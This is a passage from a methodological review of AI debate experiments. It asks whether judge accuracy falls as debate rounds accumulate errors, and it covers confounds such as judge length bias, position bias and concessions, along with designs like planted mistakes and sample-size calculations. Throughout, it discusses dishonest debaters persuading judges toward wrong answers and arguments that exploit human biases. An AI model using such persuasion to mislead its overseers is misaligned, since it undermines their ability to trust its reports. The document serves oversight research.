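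Researchers often name a cause anyway. Lin and colleagues attributed the small decline after their third round to noise and accumulated errors. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), in which a prosecutor and a defender argue before a judge about whether content is hate speech, warns that too many rounds may introduce noise or over-interpretation. Either explanation may be right, but several other factors can also change accuracy across rounds, and each needs its own control.

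### Causes in the judge

A longer transcript gives the judge more to read and more chances to get confused. This lowers accuracy, mostly for weak judges, which may be why GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse after round two on debates that GPT-4-Turbo judged about equally well at every length. One way to test for this is to pad a short debate, so that the judge reads one real round followed by four rounds' worth of text that only rewords the opening speeches. If accuracy drops as much as it does when those four rounds are real, the extra reading is enough to explain the drop.

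*MADRAG* (2026) shows why such a control matters. One model argues for the merits of a student essay, a sceptic replies, and a judge scores the essay. With a second round, agreement with the reference scores dropped sharply. The judge had more to read, but both debaters also had another chance to make bad points, and the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the drop.

Changing the amount of text can also change verdicts in both directions. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini graded 120 recorded episodes of AI agents at work as pass or fail, once from shortened records and once from full ones. Eight verdicts changed, five from fail to pass and three from pass to fail. The net change was two, so comparing average pass rates would miss most of the changed verdicts.

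Judges may also favour whoever writes more. Khan and colleagues had Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo debate with speeches of 100, 200 or 300 words, and GPT-4-Turbo as judge preferred the longer ones. Any difference in length grows with extra rounds, so a debater who writes 20 more words per speech is 120 words ahead after six rounds. If judges favour length, accuracy rises with depth when the honest debater writes more and falls when the dishonest one does. Khan and colleagues controlled length by asking for 100 words per speech and discarding speeches with fewer than 70 or more than 150. A stricter control would match the two sides' word counts in every round.

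Model judges also tend to favour the answer in a particular position, such as answer A over answer B, whichever debater defends it. This bias was strongest in GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Khan and colleagues suspected that weaker models were guessing. Suppose a judge is right in 85% of the debates it reads carefully, but in the rest it simply picks the first answer and is right half the time. If it does this in 14% of one-round debates and 31% of five-round debates, its accuracy falls from 80% to 74%, even if the debaters make no mistakes.

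To reduce this bias, the researchers had the judge read every transcript twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time. The same procedure could measure judge strain. A judge that relies on position changes its verdict when the order changes, so if the two verdicts disagree more often in longer debates, the judge is guessing more. The judge's stated confidence is a poor substitute, because GPT-4-Turbo was still more than 98% confident in 25% of the cases where swapping reversed its verdict.

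### Causes in the speeches

A longer debate uses more computation, which tends to raise accuracy and can hide accumulated error. Arcadia Alignment controlled for this by letting the proposer think for as many tokens as the critique and rebuttal had used. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* instead doubled the computation in consultancy by having two independent consultants each write and defend a solution. Macro-F1 rose by 0.021 for the larger Qwen pair, which could be chance, and fell by 0.056 for the smaller one, so more text from one side evidently did not replace a critic. For the larger pair, the full debate did no better than a version with a single critique, though it used about 60,000 tokens per problem, twice as many.

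Accuracy can level off because the evidence has run out or the debaters are repeating it. This is most likely when judges cannot see the story being debated. In that setting, 81% of the human judges who answered a questionnaire for Khan and colleagues said they relied mostly on quotations. An experimenter can count how many new words of the story each round reveals. A second group of judges could read only the quotations, in their original order. If both groups' accuracy levels off at the same round, the supply of evidence probably explains the plateau.

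Concessions raise judge accuracy as debates get longer, because a dishonest debater who concedes reveals the right answer to the judge, and each extra round is another chance to concede. This gain could cancel a real loss from accumulated error. In its 2023 update, Anthropic said its debaters had to be able to argue reasonably for wrong answers as well as right ones before it would run further experiments. Removing debates with concessions afterwards would be a mistake, because they probably involve easier questions. It is better to keep them and report concessions separately at each debate length.

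Debaters may also be unable to sustain several rounds, in which case accuracy would stay flat or fall even if no error accumulated. Anthropic reported that in its earlier attempts, models didn't engage with their opponents and weren't coherent enough for multiple rounds, so it tested only opening statements. Reading a sample of second-round speeches would show whether they respond to the first-round speeches.

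### Causes in the choice of debates

If judges are right 97% of the time after one round, more rounds can add at most three points, so a real benefit will look like a plateau. Losses would still be visible. Flat accuracy near 100% is therefore better evidence against accumulated error than flat accuracy at 75%, where there is more room for gains to offset losses.

The ceiling on judge accuracy may be well below 100%. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, a model judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time. The floor may also be high. Anthropic's "blind" judge, which saw only the question and the two answers, was right 67.2% of the time, compared with 73.1% for a judge that read the debate. If later rounds made the debate useless and the judge went back to its own guess, accuracy would fall by only about six points. An experiment on depth should therefore report both baselines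 and use questions on which they are far apart.

Debate length must not depend on how hard the question is, as it probably did when Michael and colleagues let judges choose when to stop. Drawing the length at random before the debate starts prevents this.

The same problem arises when a system sends only some cases to a long debate. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* describes a system with a gate that lets some cases skip the full trial. A difference in accuracy between the two tracks would mostly reflect differences between the cases, so the researchers removed the gate and gave every case the long trial. Accuracy fell from 79.95% to 74.47% on one dataset and from 73.49% to 72.23% on another. Case difficulty can't explain the drops, because the cases were the same, but any of the causes in the judge or the speeches still could.

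Unreadable outputs usually inflate measured accuracy as exchanges get longer, as they would have in Shu's study. Of the programs lost there in the first round of discussion, 31.1% had started with a 4–3 vote, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. The usual control, which both Shu and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used, is to compare only questions that are usable at every length. This makes the comparison fair, but the remaining questions are easier than the original set.

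An experimenter can also calculate how much the missing cases could affect accuracy by counting them all as wrong and then all as right. In Shu's study, 277 of 600 programs were missing after the first round, and the majority was right on about 92% of the rest, so accuracy on the full set could have been from about 50% to 96%.

### What would count as compounding

Showing that errors compound requires measuring e, the chance that the honest debater makes a new mistake in a given round, and c, the chance that such a mistake turns a correct verdict into a wrong one. Each round then makes a fraction ec of the remaining correct verdicts wrong. If the honest debater makes a new mistake in 10% of rounds and one in five of those mistakes changes the verdict, the loss is 2% per round, as in the opening example.

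The human error tables cover only debates that ended in the wrong verdict, so they provide neither number. To find e, readers would have to check every debate, including those the honest side won, preferably without knowing the verdict.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that critics approved a wrong solution in 7% to 20% of debates, depending on the pair. They rejected a correct one in 1% to 2% of debates about puzzles and 3% to 11% of debates about code. But each critic took only one position, before the speeches began, so these figures can't show how mistakes add up over rounds.

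Repeated mistakes make e harder to measure. In one of the code debates, the critic traced a correct program by hand, forgot that a counter goes down at the end of each pass, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the omission, but the critic repeated the trace. The second speech added no new mistake, so counting both speeches as errors would make a single misunderstanding look like accumulation.

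A debater can also make a mistake but lose for another reason. In another debate, a program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the correct output was 1. The honest critic named this input but wrongly claimed that the program printed 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, ignored the objection, cited a special case for zero that wasn't in the code, and approved the program with 99% confidence. The critic's mistake therefore probably didn't cause the loss.

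In recursive debate, accuracy can fall with depth even if neither debater makes a mistake. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol that catches a wrong answer with probability ρ^(−d), where d is the number of levels and ρ measures how many separate groups of sub-answers could each overturn the answer above them. With ρ = 2 and five levels, it catches one wrong answer in 32. This decline is geometric, as in the error formula, but it comes from the protocol's rules. A debater defending a right answer can still win every time if there is a suitable way to split up the question. Reporting accuracy separately for right and wrong answers would show this pattern.

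More care wouldn't prevent a loss to an obfuscated argument, so a reader who labels mistakes should record such losses separately from careless mistakes.

The kind of mistake also matters if developers want to train on the verdicts. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that random errors should average out over training, so the concern is systematic error, for example from claims that exploit human biases. If so, a 2% loss of accuracy per round spread evenly over all questions would be less serious than the same loss concentrated on one type of question.

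### Designs that could show it

The simplest design is to cut the same transcript after each round and give each version to a different judge who hasn't seen the others. The questions, debaters and shared speeches are then the same at every length. The experimenter can count how many verdicts change from right to wrong with each added round, and how many change from wrong to right.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* came closest to this with its short and full versions of each debate. The share of verdicts that differed and the shift in the error rate together give the number of changes in each direction:

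| Debater and judge | Problems | Verdicts that changed | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 120 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 119 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 976 | 36 | 14 | 22 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 982 | 63 | 37 | 26 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 988 | 132 | 67 | 65 |

The smaller Qwen pair's accuracy would look flat on a graph, but the extra speeches overturned 65 of about 765 correct verdicts (8.5%, or a little over 4% per round). By itself, this pattern is what we would expect if errors compounded and corrections happened to cancel them.

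In 104 of the 132 cases, the judge went from rejecting a solution to approving it, which suggests a different cause. Approvals of wrong solutions rose from 11.1% to 14.9% of all verdicts, while rejections of correct ones fell from 11.4% to 7.5%. The judge, Qwen3-4B, seems to have become more likely to approve a solution after reading the proposer's defense of it, whether or not the solution was correct. Some changes may also be noise, so the design needs one more control, in which the judge reads the same short transcript twice.

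Cutting transcripts short has two weaknesses. A debater who expects five rounds may save good evidence for later, so a transcript cut after round one could be worse than a real one-round debate. Each cut also changes both the arguments and the amount of reading, so researchers can't separate the effect of a bad speech from the effect of judge fatigue. Padding the shorter versions would help with the second problem.

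A more direct way to measure c is to plant a mistake. The experimenter could take debates about the supply ship story that the honest side wins and insert the false claim that a full tank covers twice the distance it does. The claim would appear in round one of some debates and round five of others, and the debaters would continue from there. In a control group, the experimenter would reword the same speech without adding a mistake. If the mistake lowers accuracy by 5 points in round one but by 20 in round five, the debaters or the judge mostly repair early mistakes, and a longer debate is safer than the geometric formula implies.

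Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than natural ones. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides solutions to difficult problems with their flaws annotated, and proposes using them to check whether debaters find the real flaw or persuade the judge with a plausible but wrong argument. This check would also help measure mistakes, since a critic that wins with an invented objection has made a mistake even though the verdict is right. Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in the history of a single model, but no published study appears to have planted a mistake in a judged debate and traced it through to the verdict.

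The experimenter can also replace one party with a perfect one. For example, an expert with the answer and plenty of time could correct the honest debater's speeches from round three onwards. If accuracy then stops falling, the honest debater's mistakes caused the decline. If it keeps falling, the cause is the judge or the dishonest debater. A perfect judge is harder to define, because a judge that knows the answer doesn't need the debate. A much stronger model, or several careful people, deciding from the transcript alone would be a reasonable substitute.

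Several studies have replaced the judge for whole debates, with different results. A stronger judge made little difference to the full debates of the larger Qwen pair, so the critic was probably what limited accuracy. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, weak debaters with a strong judge did better than strong debaters with a weak judge, which suggests that the judge limited accuracy. When Kenton and colleagues used a weaker judge, a third turn began to help. None of these comparisons replaces a participant at a chosen step, so they show who limits accuracy but not whether errors build up.

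The judge also can't be too weak. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Irving and Askell's idea that debate helps only judges above a minimum level of ability. A judge below that level would do equally badly with careful and careless debaters. The paper also notes that choosing suitable tasks for debate experiments is difficult. Most published advice of this kind is about tasks, baselines and debater quality, and little of it is about depth.

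An experimenter can also vary the number of rounds while holding the total text fixed. Each side might get 600 words, split into one speech of 600, two of 300, four of 150 or six of 100. If accuracy still changes, the cause is the exchange itself, not extra reading or computation. A flat result would be harder to interpret, because debaters who make mistakes at a constant rate per word would make the same number in all four versions. Errors could still compound in debates that grow in total length.

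For recursive debate, the most informative design is to label every node of the tree as true or false. The honest debater is in a winning position as long as he is right about the disputed sub-claim. A slip is a step that takes him from a winning position to a losing one, and researchers can use the labels to identify it. Arithmetic tasks like the prime-counting example suit this design because software can label the nodes.

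Labelling steps also takes fewer debates than comparing accuracy at different depths. Suppose 150 five-level debates give 750 labelled steps, 15 of which are slips. The slip rate is then 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.2% to 3.3% if the steps are independent. The comparison also requires the number of debates needed to detect the same loss in the accuracy curve.

### How many debates it takes

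Suppose accuracy starts at 80% and each of four added rounds loses 2% of it. It ends at 0.80 × 0.98⁴, or about 74%. The number of debates needed at each length is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.738, this is 7.85 × 0.353 / 0.00386, or about 720 debates at each length.

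Using the same questions at both lengths reduces the sample needed, because a hard question lowers accuracy at both. If the correlation between the two results on a question is 0.5, about 360 questions are enough. Judging the same transcript both in full and cut short reduces the sample further, and its size then depends on how many verdicts change. If the added rounds turn 6.2% of all verdicts from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, about 125 debates are enough. If another 5% of verdicts change at random in each direction, about 330 are needed.

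The next table applies both methods to the studies that compared debate lengths. It treats each study as if it had measured plain accuracy, starting from 80%. The last column assumes that 10% of verdicts change between the two lengths.

| Study | Questions at each length | Smallest fall likely to show up with separate questions | With the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | 100 | 17.6 points | 8.8 points |
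| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, puzzles | 120 | 16.0 points | 8.0 points |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024), one task | 128 | 15.4 points | 7.8 points |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | 400 | 8.5 points | 4.4 points |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024), five tasks without hidden text | 640 | 6.6 points | 3.5 points |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, code | 976 | 5.3 points | 2.8 points |
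| Lin and colleagues | 11,100 | 1.5 points | 0.8 points |

If each debate length used separate questions, only the studies in the last two rows could reliably detect the six-point fall in the example. If both lengths used the same questions, studies with 400 or more questions could too. A loss of 1% per round, which would leave accuracy near 77%, would be harder to detect. Even with the same questions at both lengths, only the code problems and the benchmark of Lin and colleagues would be large enough to detect it.

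Some researchers choose the number of rounds on much less evidence. *When Order Matters* (2026) chose four rounds for group discussions because accuracy rose until round four and then levelled off in a pilot with 50 graduate-level science questions. The researchers averaged results over several combinations of models, which reduces noise from the models but not from the choice of questions. With 50 questions, noise from the choice of questions alone can amount to six or seven percentage points.

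Repeated verdicts on the same question add less information than verdicts on new questions. If each question gets m verdicts with correlation r between them, the total number needed rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With six verdicts per question and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.5, so the 720 debates needed rise to 1,800, spread over 300 questions. The human judges in Khan and colleagues' final test saw only 47 questions. Six verdicts on each would make 282, which at the same correlation would be about as informative as 113 independent verdicts.

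When several verdicts come from the same question, researchers can calculate uncertainty by resampling whole questions instead of single verdicts. Shu did so because several of the 600 programs were attempts at the same problem. Arcadia Alignment's tree experiment had tens of thousands of exchanges per question but only 28 questions, so its sample size for generalising to new questions is closer to 28.
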